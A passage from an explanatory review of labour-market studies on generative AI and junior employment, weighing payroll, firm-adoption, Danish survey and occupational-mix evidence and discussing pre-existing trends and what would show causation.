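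Another possible explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose. To account for this, the researchers compared occupations within the same firm in the same month, so a firm that cut all its hiring equally would not affect the result. They also found a similar pattern after leaving out technology firms and computing jobs. These checks can't rule out some other change that affected junior office workers but not, say, junior maintenance staff at the same firm.

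A relative fall of 13 per cent measures the change in exposed jobs compared with other jobs, not the share of jobs lost. If exposed jobs fell from 100 to 94 while the others grew from 100 to 108, the relative fall would be 13 per cent, but more than half of it would come from growth in the comparison group.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) uses differences in when firms adopted generative AI to study its effect on employment, with data on 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mostly because adopters hired fewer junior workers, while senior employment kept growing. However, firms choose whether to adopt, and those already planning to move to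 a smaller, more senior staff might also be more likely to adopt AI, which could explain some of the decline.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that using chatbots had little or no effect on Danish workers' pay or hours. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and its difference-in-differences estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than about 1 per cent. This is strong evidence against a large early effect on people who already had jobs. But a comparison between workers would miss graduates who were never hired, and the American studies describe harm to that group.

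In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing across the whole American workforce, and found no clear break in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Their result doesn't contradict the payroll study as directly as it seems to, because a loss confined to young people in a few occupations could be too small to show up in such a broad measure.

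The most serious challenge comes from *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and colleagues, 2026), which used unemployment insurance records and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. If exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging, the assumption of parallel trends fails, and some of the later gap would have appeared without AI. AI could still have widened that gap after 2022, even if something else opened it.

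On balance, the evidence that young people in jobs exposed to AI fell behind is stronger than the evidence that AI was the reason. The payroll, Danish and occupational-mix studies use data that end in 2025 or earlier, so they don't cover the effects of newer systems.

A fall in junior hiring at many firms soon after each introduced AI would be persuasive evidence that AI caused it, provided that hiring had not already been declining and did not fall similarly at comparable firms that had yet to introduce AI. The evidence would be strongest if the timing depended on something unrelated to the firms' staffing plans, such as when a software supplier happened to reach them. Records of actual AI use would also be better than guesses based on job titles or advertisements.

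If junior hiring in occupations exposed to AI recovered as interest rates fell, even though firms were using more AI, that would be evidence against AI having caused the decline. Even stronger evidence would be that firms that barely used AI had cut the same junior jobs by just as much, unless they had stopped hiring because they expected to use it soon.
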